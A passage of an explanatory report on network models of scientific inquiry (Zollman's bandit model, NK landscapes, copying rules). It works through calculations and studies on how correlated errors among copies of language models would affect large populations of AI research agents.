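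Frey and Šešelja also worked with AnneMarie Borg and Christian Straßer on models in which scientists exchange arguments instead of counts. These models build on Phan Minh Dung's formal theory of argument, which treats a debate as a set of claims, some of which attack others. For instance, someone might attack the claim that method A beats method B by claiming that A's test data leaked into its training data. That attack fails if someone shows that the result holds up on fresh data. Someone who hears only the objection will think worse of A than someone who hears the whole exchange.

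Frey and Šešelja report in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* that Borg and colleagues did not find the Zollman effect in this setting. According to Zollman, whether communication helped in these simulations depended on how agents shared information and whether they were willing to pass on arguments against their current position. The results may differ from the bandit model's partly because criticism can pass between the camps. People working on the old method can find a flaw in the new one, and its defenders can answer. Two of the four researchers also wrote the robustness study, so these findings are not fully independent of it.

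Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, changed what an agent can believe and say. Their pluralist agents hold several theories at once, make separate predictions under each, and weight each theory by how well supported it is. Their monist agents have a single model that they adjust to fit whatever they observe. Their example is the eighteenth-century dispute about combustion. On the phlogiston theory, a burning object releases a substance and should get lighter, while on the oxygen theory it takes something in and should get heavier.

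One simulation has 24 agents in a complete network. For 80 rounds, all of them observe objects losing mass as they burn, and then the evidence starts to show objects gaining mass. Four agents get clear evidence of the gain, and the other twenty get only weak evidence. When agents share how strongly they support each theory, the twenty come to accept the oxygen theory almost completely. When agents share only their predictions under each theory, the twenty move towards the oxygen theory even more slowly than with no communication, although their predictions improve slightly. The content of the messages makes a large difference even though the links stay the same.

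Hallgren and colleagues also compared network shapes. The change of theory spread faster in the complete network and the wheel than in a network of two tight communities joined by a few links, and in the cycle it was still under way when the simulation ended. The agents in this model do not choose their experiments, so the result is not evidence against the Zollman effect. They receive observations that bear on both theories whatever they believe, so evidence about each theory keeps arriving even if agents stop using it. Under these conditions, extra links spread good results faster, and there is no lock-in for sparse links to prevent. An operator could create these conditions by giving each method a fixed share of test runs regardless of what the agents think of it.

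### Biased members and a changing world

All of these agents report honestly. In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, Holman and Bruner (2015) added agents to the bandit model who only want to persuade the community of their own view. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, more connected networks then did better, probably in large part because honest results diluted the biased ones. If one agent in a ring of ten is biased, each of its two neighbours gets a third of its evidence from an agent that will never change its view. In a complete network of ten, every honest agent sees the biased agent's results alongside nine honest sets, including its own. Fewer links therefore protect a group against misleading results that arise by chance, but can expose some members to persistent bias. A research agent could have the same effect on its neighbours without intending to mislead, if an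 error in its evaluation code always favoured one method.

The models so far also assume that the better theory stays better. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) drops that assumption. If everyone uses the option that is best today, the group is slow to notice when another overtakes it, and fast communication makes it more likely that everyone will use the same option. In this model, when the world changes quickly enough, a network with only strong links, along which agents learn rapidly from one another, does little better than chance. AI research agents could face the same problem, because a method that failed on last year's AI models may work on this year's. Some agents would then need to keep checking rejected methods indefinitely, whereas Zollman's groups needed diversity only for a while.

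### What idealised models may recommend

| Assumption | Change | Effect on the sparse network's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The methods are almost equally good | The better method's success rate goes from 0.501 to 0.525 (ten agents, 1,000 trials per round) | Vanishes |
| Agents make 1,000 trials per round | Fewer trials per round | Grows |
| Groups have about ten members | 100 members | Shrinks to less than one percentage point |
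| Agents are open-minded | Very strong initial opinions | Reverses within 10,000 rounds |
| Agents choose greedily | They often try the other option at random | Reverses, measured by average payoff |
| Agents choose greedily | Upper confidence bound or Thompson sampling | Neither network can drop the better method for good |
| Agents switch at once and never criticise | They wait before switching, or criticise one another | Vanishes in some hard problems |
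| Agents share counts of successes | They share arguments | Borg and colleagues did not find it |
| Only methods in use produce evidence | Evidence on every theory keeps arriving | No lock-in to prevent, and dense networks revise faster |
| Everyone reports honestly | Some members push a fixed view | Reverses |
| The better option stays the same | It changes quickly | Diversity remains useful, and strong links alone do little better than chance |

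Researchers disagree about what advice, if any, a result this sensitive can support. In the preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues argued that only results that hold across many models and settings should guide real communities, and they called cutting links "a robustly poor recommendation". They argued that most of the factors that determine whether cutting links helps are unknown when research begins. A community rarely knows how many people will work on a problem, how much data they will collect or whether some of them are biased. It can't know how far apart the rival theories are, since that is what it is trying to find out.

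They thought three findings were robust enough to use: temporary disagreement helps a community avoid rejecting good theories, the network matters little when inquiry is easy, and there is always a better remedy than cutting links. The milder published article drops the general rule about advice and concludes that the results should, "at least to some degree", lower confidence that such network effects are common in real communities.

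The argument from ignorance is weaker for research agents than for human scientists. An operator knows how many agents it runs and how large their batches are, and it can set the rule they use to choose between methods, but it still doesn't know how close the rival methods are. Even the known quantities fit the model only loosely, because a research project is rarely a series of identical trials with a fixed chance of success.

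A common defence of simple models is that they show how something could happen. If the claim is that something is impossible, a single case is enough to refute it, however unrealistic the model. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that words could not get their meanings by convention unless people already had a language in which to agree on them, and Brian Skyrms answered with models in which signals acquire meaning through simple learning. Zollman's models likewise provide a counterexample to the principle that more data always helps. But Rosenstock and colleagues think that Zollman and his readers want more from his models. They call them "how-potentially" stories, which point to something that might be happening in real communities and deserves further study. That purpose requires some robustness, since an effect confined to a small set of conditions is less likely to occur in practice.

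Frey and Šešelja doubt that a model is worth much if it only shows that something is possible. They cite the economist Paul Pfleiderer's parody, a model of drinking that leaves out liver disease, drunk driving and lost jobs, and so implies that people should drink during all their waking hours. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but nobody learns anything about alcohol from it. They argue that when a model is unrealistic in many ways at once, no one can tell which unrealistic assumption produced the result. They propose varying the parameters, then replacing the unrealistic assumptions with better ones, to see whether the result survives. *Some lessons from simulations of scientific disagreements* also objects that these models give conflicting results, and that nobody has yet established which kind of real inquiry each of them represents.

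Much of the work in the table is the testing that Frey and Šešelja ask for, and it has made Zollman's result more useful by narrowing it to conditions that someone could check: the methods are nearly equally good, the agents choose greedily and change their minds quickly, they report honestly, and evidence about a method stops when they stop using it. Where all of these hold, the simulations give a reason to worry about full sharing. They give no reason to prefer cutting links to changing one of the other conditions, which is often easier. Setting the parameters for a group of research agents would still require measuring how often the agents return to a method they have dropped and how large the differences between competing methods usually are.

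## From ten scientists to a million similar agents

In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, the Zollman effect almost disappeared as groups grew from ten members to 100. If that trend continues, a million agents could all safely read every result. The trend holds only if the agents differ enough in their starting beliefs and in their mistakes, and copies of one AI model may not differ enough.

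The calculations below are original to this report, so each one includes its steps. They use the bandit model with two hypotheses, in the case where the new method is better.

### The most confident agent

In a complete network, all agents see the same results, so each round multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor and the agents stay in the same order of confidence. The last to drop the new method is therefore the agent that started with the highest prior, *p*, assumed here to be above one half. The group locks in when that agent drops the method.

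1. The agent's odds against the new method start at (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, which is less than 1. It gives up when they rise above 1.
2. Because the new method is better, these odds stay at their starting value on average, as in the earlier calculation for Thompson sampling. They behave like a gambler's stake in a fair game.
3. The game can end in two ways. Either the agent gives up, with the odds against at 1 or slightly more, or it goes on testing forever and the odds against shrink towards zero.
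4. The average over the two endings must equal the starting value, and the second ending contributes nothing to it. So the chance of giving up, multiplied by the average odds against at that moment, equals (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. Those odds are at least 1, so the chance of giving up is at most (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

This is Ville's inequality again. The bound is close to the true chance when each round brings only weak evidence, because the odds then barely overshoot 1. If the most confident agent starts with a credence of 0.9 in the better method, the group has at most a one-in-nine chance of ever dropping it.

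Zollman's agents draw their priors at random between 0 and 1. With *N* agents, the chance that all the priors fall below some value *x* is *x* to the power *N*, so the highest prior has probability density *N* *x*^(*N* − 1). If even the highest is below one half, which has probability 2^(−*N*), nobody ever tests the new method and the group is certain to fail. The average bound is therefore

2^(−*N*) + ∫ *N* *x*^(*N* − 1) × (1 − *x*) ÷ *x* d*x*, with *x* running from ½ to 1.

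The integral comes to *N* ÷ (*N* − 1) × (1 − 2^(1 − *N*)) − (1 − 2^(−*N*)). Adding the first term leaves

(1 − 2^(1 − *N*)) ÷ (*N* − 1),

which is almost exactly 1 ÷ (*N* − 1) for all but the smallest groups.

| Agents in a complete network | Chance of dropping the better method, at most |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

The formula fits the simulations. It gives a complete network of six agents a success rate of at least 81 percent. Zollman's six-agent networks succeeded between 80 and 90 percent of the time, and the complete network should be near the bottom of that range. For 100 agents, the formula gives a failure rate of at most 1.01 percent, and Rosenstock and colleagues' complete network failed in 0.88 percent of runs.

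A cycle can at best avoid every failure of the complete network, so the Zollman effect can be no larger than the complete network's failure rate. For a million agents with priors like these, cutting links could raise the chance of success by at most one in a million.

A larger group is safer because it has more extreme members. Among a million random priors, the highest is typically about 0.999999, and the agent with that prior keeps testing until the evidence against the new method reaches about a million to one. Bala and Goyal's infinite line was safe for the same reason when its members' priors were spread widely enough.

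### A million copies with one prior

A million copies of one model that start from the same instructions and the same reading may all begin with nearly the same opinion. If every copy has a prior of 0.6, the highest prior is also 0.6, so the bound is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67, whether there are ten agents or a million. If every copy starts below one half, none of them ever tries the new method. Varied priors lower the bound much only if some agents start out very confident in the new method. With priors spread between 0.3 and 0.7, the bound cannot fall below 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43, however many agents there are.

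The true chance of failure can be much lower than 0.67, depending on how much evidence the agents gather before they reconsider. Suppose the new method succeeds 50.1 percent of the time if it is better and 49.9 percent if it is worse. Each failure then multiplies the odds against it by 501/499, and agents with a prior of 0.6 fall below one half once they have seen 102 more failures than successes. If they read each result as it arrives and cancel all their other runs as soon as they fall below one half, testing ends the first time failures outnumber successes by 102. The chance that this ever happens is (499/501)^102, or about 0.66, which is almost the full bound, and it is the same for a million agents as for one.

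Suppose that half a million agents each finish 1,000 trials before any reconsiders. The group then has 500 million results to judge by, and chance alone will practically never make a better method look worse in a sample that large.

To see this, let the new method's success rate be 0.5 + *f*. In *M* trials it succeeds *M*(0.5 + *f*) times on average, with a standard deviation of about √*M* ÷ 2. Its successes fall short of half the trials only if they are *M* × *f* below average, which is 2*f*√*M* standard deviations. The chance of this is about

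Φ(−2*f*√*M*),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below *z* standard deviations from its mean. For *f* = 0.001 and *M* = 5,000, this is Φ(−0.14), the 44 percent already given for the first round with ten agents. For *M* = 500 million it is Φ(−44.7), which is zero for any practical purpose.

### Half a million agents worth ten

That result assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Research agents could easily share errors, for instance by running the same faulty evaluation script or testing on the same unrepresentative data. Survey statisticians use a formula of Leslie Kish's to work out how many independent observations a set of correlated ones is worth, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of language models. If the errors of any two of *n* agents have correlation ρ, the group is worth

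*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. As *n* grows, this approaches 1 ÷ ρ and never exceeds it. With a correlation of only 0.1, half a million agents are worth 500,000 ÷ 50,000.9, or about ten. Their 500 million trials carry as much information as 10,000 independent ones, and the chance that the total points the wrong way is Φ(−0.2), or 0.42.

The same figure follows from the size of the shared error. The typical error of 0.016 in one agent's 1,000 trials corresponds to a variance of 0.00025. If a tenth of that variance is common to all agents, the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.005. Averaging over half a million agents removes nearly all the rest of the error but leaves the shared error, which is five times the 0.001 difference the agents are trying to detect.

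Agents that know about the correlation can allow for it. Suppose the shared error in the first round is −0.005, so the new method appears to succeed 49.6 percent of the time instead of 50.1. Agents that treat the round as ten agents' worth of evidence multiply the odds in favour of the new method by about 0.73. With a prior of 0.6, their odds fall from 1.5 to 1.09, which still favours the new method, so they keep testing it.

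Agents that treat all 500 million trials as independent see four million more failures than successes, so they multiply their odds by (499/501)^4,000,000. That number has nearly 7,000 zeros after the decimal point, and even the agent that started at 0.999999 gives up at once. The one-in-a-million bound no longer applies, because the fair-game argument holds only if agents judge correctly how likely each result is. When they misjudge this, almost any shared error large enough to reverse the sign of the result will lock the group in after a single round. The chance of failure for a million agents with widely varied priors then rises from one in a million to about 0.42.

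In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) tested how badly this kind of double counting distorts conclusions. A small language model read short memos about invented companies and estimated each company's revenue. Each memo was slightly off, so every report on it inherited the same error. With one report per company, a standard 95 percent interval contained the true revenue 94 percent of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, a method that treated them as independent produced much narrower intervals, which contained the true revenue only 26 percent of the time. When the same method used 16 reports from 16 different memos, its intervals contained the true revenue 93 percent of the time.

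Readers of a shared archive may not be able to tell these cases apart. In Bara's example, two reports match, and each comes from a source that is right 70 percent of the time. The chance that they are right is still 70 percent if the second report copies the first, but about 84 percent if the sources are independent. The text of the reports can be identical in both cases, so no rule that uses the reports alone can give the right probability in both. The archive also has to record where each result came from.

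### Errors that change and errors that stay

Sparse links help with a shared error only if it changes from round to round. For example, all the agents might test on the same sample of data each day and get a new one the next day, with some samples unfavourable to the new method. In the earlier bad round, the new method appeared to succeed 49.6 percent of the time. If half a million agents with a prior of 0.6 are in a ring, each sees only three sets of 1,000 trials. It gives up if they contain at least 102 more failures than successes, which means a measured success rate of 48.3 percent or less. Chance in those trials has to lower the rate by the other 1.3 percentage points, which happens for only about 7 percent of the agents. The rest go on testing and get a new sample the next day. Over 100 rounds, the shared errors average out to about 0.0005, half the difference between the methods.

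In a complete network, agents that count every trial as independent would all have stopped on the first day. Agents that discount properly would have continued, but they share one prior and, after discounting, one small stream of useful evidence, so their chance of eventually giving up could be as high as 0.67. In the ring, local results vary so much that some of the half a million agents would almost certainly persist. Sparse links can therefore still make a large difference for copies with the same prior and a shared error that keeps changing, even at a scale where varied priors would have made such links unnecessary.

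A fixed error is a different problem. If a bug in everyone's evaluation script always takes half a percentage point off the new method's score, the method will appear to succeed 49.6 percent of the time on every day of testing. Agents will reject it quickly in a complete network and slowly in a ring. Rearranging the links can't help because all the agents' evidence contains the error, so someone has to measure the outcome another way.

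### How alike present models are

Language models largely share fixed errors, at least when they answer questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated the two kinds of error directly. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions about quantities one can only estimate, such as how many objects of some kind exist. For each model and question, they compared the average error over hundreds of attempts with the variation between attempts. The average error is the fixed part because it affects every copy of the model every time it answers that question.

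For a typical model, the fixed part made up 91 percent of the variance in its errors. Once the researchers subtracted it, the errors of agents on the same team were uncorrelated. So the copies behaved like independent draws around a shared wrong answer. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent compared with a single agent, whereas independent draws centred on the truth would have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent. Three rounds of debate brought the answers closer together but left the fixed part practically unchanged.

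Repeated use of one model gives similar results on other tasks. Bara found a correlation of 0.72 between the errors of repeated readings of the same memo. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 when models repeatedly judged whether to accept the same answers. Ten of these ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

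Using different models helps only modestly because their errors are still correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured an average correlation of 0.59 between models. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than teams of copies of one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Kohli had nine models from seven families classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different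 companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli also estimated that human panels on his tasks were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The comparison is rough because he drew ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, which treats the people as interchangeable.

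More capable models may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

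When members of a group share errors, a majority vote can miss the right answer even though some members have it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, because models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option. This is a reason for a research group not to let the majority decide which methods anyone may test.

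The next table shows how correlations of these sizes would affect the bandit model if they carried over to experimental results. Half a million agents run 1,000 trials each, and the last two columns give the chance that the pooled results favour the wrong method.

| Correlation between agents' errors | Independent agents' worth | New method succeeds 50.1% of the time | New method succeeds 51% of the time |
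|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.26 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 0.39 | 2.6 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 0.59 | 1.7 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

When the methods are nearly equal, even a correlation of 0.01 leaves a large chance of error, and any correlation above 0.1 makes the result close to a coin toss. When the methods differ by one percentage point, the agents' similarity matters much more. Half a million agents with a correlation of 0.1 would rarely be wrong, while near-identical agents would be wrong a quarter of the time.

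But these studies measured correlations between answers, and experiments have a source of independence that answers lack. If two copies of a model train the same network from different random starting points, the chance variation in each run is independent, however similar the copies are. The copies would still share errors in writing the test code, choosing the data and interpreting ambiguous results. None of these studies measured how much of an agent's experimental error comes from those steps, or whether it stays the same from one round to the next. The figure for real experiments could be far below 0.39, though the table shows that on a hard problem it would have to be very low.

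Many of the models are also small or have stronger successors. Fortuna and Bertalanič's models had at most 72 billion parameters, and Kohli's panel included GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect the remaining errors to be more independent.

### Larger groups, more predictable outcomes

A population of copies can also develop a shared preference that none of its members had at the start. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and has no information about the rest of the group.

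Running a language model for every move in a large population would cost too much. Flint and colleagues instead extracted the model's probability of choosing each word given each possible memory, and used those probabilities to simulate the game. In direct comparisons, the simulations closely matched games the models played themselves.

The groups nearly always agreed on one word, and the larger the group, the more predictable the word. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, groups of three settled on the favoured word in 60 percent of runs, groups of ten in 72 percent, groups of 100 in 98 percent and groups of 1,000 practically always. The size at which the outcome became certain varied with the model and the words, from two agents to about 10,000. In a small group, a word that gets ahead early by luck quickly fills everyone's memory and wins. In a large group, early luck averages out, and the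 outcome depends on how the model responds to its memories.

Testing a single agent would not have revealed which word a population would adopt. Some populations settled on a word although individual agents had no preference at the start, and others settled on the word that individual agents preferred less. For one pair of words, individual Llama agents preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to choose the other. The result could also depend on the model. For the pair "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although individual agents of all four models started out nearly neutral.

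The naming game has no right answer, so these results don't show that large groups make more mistakes. They do suggest that rerunning a large population of copies may only produce the same answer again. If ten groups of ten GPT-4o agents had played the game above, the chance that at least one group settled on the less favoured word would have been 1 − 0.72^10, or about 96 percent. Ten groups of 1,000 would all have settled on the same word. If research agents influence one another in a similar way, an operator who wants different groups to try different methods would do better with many small, separate groups of copies than with a few large ones. Flint and colleagues studied only populations in which all agents ran the same model and any two could meet, so their results don't show how sparse links or a mix of models would change the outcome.

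The bandit calculation also depends on how widely agents' priors about an untested method are spread, which neither the naming game nor the error studies provide. Research ideas from current agents tend to cluster more tightly than human papers in the same field, which suggests that the agents start with similar opinions. But an agent's proposals do not show whether it gives a rival method a probability of 0.45 or 0.01, or whether one copy in a thousand gives it 0.99. An operator could measure the spread by asking many copies, each with the notes and instructions it would have at work, how likely a given method is to win, and then checking whether their choices of experiment match their answers. In a complete network, the highest answers matter most, because the most confident agents are the last to stop testing.

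## Models of search among many possible theories

In the bandit model, everyone knows from the start what the two methods are, and they only have to learn which is better. When someone is looking for a new paradigm, the best approach may be one that nobody has thought of. She can't assign a prior to a theory she has never considered, and more trials of the existing theories won't lead her to it. She has to search, usually by altering her own approach or borrowing from someone else's.

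Landscape models of this kind of search treat each possible approach as a point whose height represents its quality, and agents move from point to point looking for higher ones. Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, counts the research question, methods, instruments and background assumptions as parts of an approach. An approach's quality depends on how well these parts work together.

### A landscape with three features

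The most widely used version is the NK landscape, which Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the 1980s to study how genes interact. An approach has N features, each set to 0 or 1. Each feature contributes a random amount that depends on its own value and the values of K other features. The height of the approach is the average of the N contributions.

Take a recipe for training an AI model with three features (architecture, optimizer and data schedule), each either old or new. Here N is 3, and K is 1 because each feature's contribution depends on itself and on the next feature in the list, with the architecture coming after the schedule. A feature contributes 0.6 if it and the next one are both old, 0.9 if both are new, 0.3 if it is new and the next one is old, and 0.2 if it is old and the next one is new. (A real NK landscape would have a separate set of random numbers for each feature.)

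| Recipe | Contributions | Height |
|---|---|---|
| All old | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 |
| One new feature | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.37 |
| Two new features | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.47 |
| All new | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |

An agent climbs by changing one feature at random and keeping the change if the recipe improves. With the all-old recipe, every change lowers the height to 0.37, so the agent stays on this local peak, a point higher than all its neighbours but not the highest on the landscape. An agent with two new features starts at a lower height, but each change it tries has a one-in-three chance of replacing the remaining old feature and reaching 0.90.

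Now suppose these two agents can see each other's recipes. If they compare at once, the second agent sees 0.60 against its own 0.47 and copies the first, and both are stuck. If they search alone for five rounds before comparing, the second agent has an 87 percent chance (1 − (2/3)⁵) of finding the best recipe, which the first agent then copies. Comparing at once fails because the second agent leaves a mediocre recipe that happens to be next to an excellent one. Both agents know exactly how good the recipes they compare are, whereas Zollman's researchers were misled by unlucky data.

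Raising K makes the landscape more rugged. If K is 0, an agent can improve each feature separately, so there is only one peak and every climber reaches it. If K is N − 1, changing one feature changes every contribution, so neighbouring points have unrelated heights. A point is a local peak if it is higher than all N of its neighbours, which in this case has a probability of 1/(N + 1). With 20 features there are 1,048,576 points, so about 50,000 are local peaks. Many studies use 20 features and a K of 5, which produces many peaks but leaves nearby points similar enough for climbing to be worthwhile.

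### The hare and the tortoise

In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman found the same effect as in the two-agent example, but in larger groups. In the version they published in 2007, 100 agents start with random solutions. Each agent looks at the solutions of the agents it is linked to and copies the best one whole if it is better than its own. Otherwise, it changes one feature of its solution at random and keeps the change if it helps.

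The networks ranged from a line to a complete network, with random and small-world networks in between. A small-world network has mostly local links, plus a few long ones that act as shortcuts. Lazer and Friedman call a network efficient if information crosses it quickly. This depends on its average path length, the mean number of links on the shortest route between two members, which is 1 in a complete network and about 34 in a line of 100 agents.

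On rugged landscapes in Lazer and Friedman's model, efficient networks did better early but worse in the long run. The copying rule explains why. In a complete network, everyone copies the best of the 100 starting points in the first round, so the other 99 disappear before anyone has explored around them. All 100 agents then try random changes to the same solution. There are 20 possible changes, and the chance that all 100 agents miss a particular one in a given round is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. The group therefore improves quickly but stops at the first local peak it reaches.

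In a line network, the best starting point spreads by at most one agent per round in each direction. Agents further away keep climbing from where they started, and some find higher peaks, which then spread along the line.

When agents on the same network copied each other more often, groups again did better at first and worse later.

Patrick Grim and colleagues studied a simpler landscape in *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes* (2013). In their model, hypotheses lie along a line, and the best one may sit on a narrow peak. Agents move part of the way towards the most successful hypothesis among their contacts, and they don't land exactly where they aim. On difficult landscapes, agents in less connected networks found the peak more often but took longer to agree. Agents in a complete network all head for the same place, so they explore fewer of the hypotheses in between.

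These results come from simulated agents that follow fixed rules. Mason and Watts's *Collaborative Learning in Networks* tested human groups and found that efficient networks did better, even on a problem that should have favoured inefficient ones.

### Small groups with a few bridges

*Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006), an early version of their 2010 article, studied an organisation divided into small teams, a more familiar structure than a hundred researchers arranged in a line.

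The simulated organisation has 280 members, each with an opinion on 100 yes-or-no questions. Each opinion starts out right, wrong or missing at random. The questions come in blocks, and a member scores points for a block only if she gets every answer in it right. With blocks of five, five right answers earn five points and four earn nothing. On each question, a member has a 0.3 probability of adopting the majority opinion among the contacts who score higher than she does.

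Every member had six contacts, at first nearly all in her own team. The researchers then redirected a share of the links to random members elsewhere in the organisation. The number of links stayed the same, so density did not affect the comparison.

The organisation reached its best final result when about 10 percent of the links were random and ran across teams. With more of these links it learned faster but its final result was worse, and with none it learned slowest and had the worst final result. The teams maintained different opinions, and the few links between them were enough to spread good combinations.

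Members in this model cannot think of new answers. They form new combinations of opinions only by copying some but not all of a colleague's opinions, so learning ends once everyone agrees. Members who also experimented would probably lose less by agreeing early.

In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) ran Zollman's second bandit model with groups of up to 96 agents and also found that an intermediate number of links was best. The two methods had success rates of 0.5 and 0.49. In groups of 12 or more, the share of agents that had found the better method after 2,000 rounds was highest at a network density of about 35 percent. Sparser groups stayed too diverse, and the better method did not reach everyone in time. After 10,000 rounds, the best density was closer to 20 percent, because sparse groups gain more from extra time.

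In groups of 48, the sparsest networks and networks with a density of 78 percent both had about 80 percent of agents using the better method after 2,000 rounds. These averages came from different outcomes. Most agents in the sparse networks were right in almost every run, while in the dense networks everyone was right in about three-quarters of runs and everyone was wrong in the rest. An operator who can examine disagreements afterwards would much prefer the sparse result, because a group that is unanimously wrong has no disagreements to examine.

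A failure rate of one in four is far above the 2 percent limit that the earlier formula gives for a complete network of 48 agents. The formula does not cover Zollman's second model, in which every agent's initial opinion is so weak that the first few dozen results outweigh it.

### Whom to copy

In Lazer and Friedman's model, everyone copies the best performer among their contacts. In *Social Learning Strategies Modify the Effect of Network Structure on Group Performance* (2016), Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic showed that which network does better depends on this rule. On NK landscapes, inefficient networks again did better when agents copied the best performer, but efficient networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts.

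A small calculation suggests why. Suppose one agent in a hundred has made a discovery, and another agent looks at three others at random. If it copies the best of the three, at least one must have the discovery, which has a 3 percent chance. If it copies the majority, at least two must have it, which has a 0.03 percent chance. Once 30 percent of the group has the discovery, the chances are 66 percent for copying the best and 22 percent for copying the majority.

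When agents copy the best performer, discoveries spread quickly, and the main danger is that the group settles on one too early. When agents copy the majority, a discovery may disappear before enough of them adopt it, and extra links help it spread. Barkoczi and Galesic also found that copying the majority in a small sample worked best on complex problems, while copying the best performer worked best on simple ones.

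In a smaller change to Lazer and Friedman's rule, Wu had agents copy a random neighbour among those doing better than themselves, instead of the best one. Agents still move only to better solutions, but different agents move to different ones. Communities using this rule started more slowly and ended with higher scores than communities that copied the best in at least 74 percent of the settings she tried, and in all of them if agents copied less often than every round. Adding links lowered the final scores of communities that copied the best but had little effect on those using Wu's rule. Her rule therefore gave agents much of the benefit of a sparse network without removing any links.

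When Wu mixed the two kinds of agents, the community's final result fell between those of the two unmixed communities. The agents that copied the best solution did better early on and ended up with the same solution as everyone else, so they benefited from the others' exploration without sharing its early disadvantage.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models agents that can collaborate as well as copy. When they collaborate, agents with different perspectives combine what they know to find solutions that none of them could have reached alone. Inefficient networks did better when agents mostly copied, and highly connected networks did better when agents mostly collaborated. In a highly connected network, agents could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later.

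In their 2022 review, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Paul Smaldino and colleagues argue that many of these results have the same cause. The review covers bandit and NK models, models of cumulative innovation and some experiments. The mechanisms it compares include sparse networks, errors in communication, and individual habits such as reluctance to change one's mind. Each either widens the range of solutions under consideration or delays consensus, which improves the final solution but makes the group take longer to reach it. The exceptions are mostly problems easy enough to solve by trial and error, and groups whose members have conflicting incentives.

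The principle does not determine how much diversity a group needs, though. Fang's isolated teams and Jonard's sparsest large groups had plenty of diversity but did badly because good solutions didn't spread.

### Groups that keep their results to themselves

Companies read the public scientific literature but often keep their own results private. Wu modelled this with two groups, one whose members share their results only with each other and one whose members share with everyone. She first put the groups in Zollman's second bandit model. The table gives the chance that each group settles on the better method when 12 agents are split equally between the groups, each agent makes one trial per round, and the methods' success rates are 0.5 and 0.49.

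| Who withholds | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Group 1 only | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.56 |

When only group 1 withholds, group 2 never sees group 1's results and explores as if it were alone. Group 1 sees everything that both groups find. If group 2 settles on the worse method, group 1 can continue with the better one. But group 1 can't stay on the worse method while group 2 uses the better one, because it would see group 2's good results and eventually switch.

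Wu describes this as a weak form of the prisoner's dilemma. Withholding helps a group if the other one shares and does it no harm if the other one withholds. She concludes that the community is best off when everyone shares. Her figures support this if success means that everyone is right, which happens in 58 percent of runs with full sharing and 56 percent when one group withholds. But the average agent's success rate is slightly higher when one group withholds, at 59.5 percent.

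Two isolated groups, as in the last row of the table, succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one finds the better method is 1 − 0.44², or 81 percent. An operator that kept two groups apart and then had them compare results could therefore do much better than the 58 percent that full sharing achieves, provided the groups don't share errors and the comparison picks the right method.

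Agents who withhold results benefit less reliably on an NK landscape. In Wu's simulations with 100 agents, the withholding group always did at least as well as the sharing group, because it could copy the others without being copied. But it did better than a community in which everyone shared in only a little over half of the settings, compared with more than 92 percent in the bandit model.

To explain the difference, she imagines four solutions, A to D, from worst to best. Agents can reach C only from A, and D only from B. The sharing group is at A and the withholding group at B. If the sharing group finds C first, the withholding group copies it and never finds D. In a fully sharing community, everyone would have moved to B and searched around it together until someone found D. Small withholding groups lost most often in this way because they had too few agents to search thoroughly around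 a promising solution.

### One adviser for everyone

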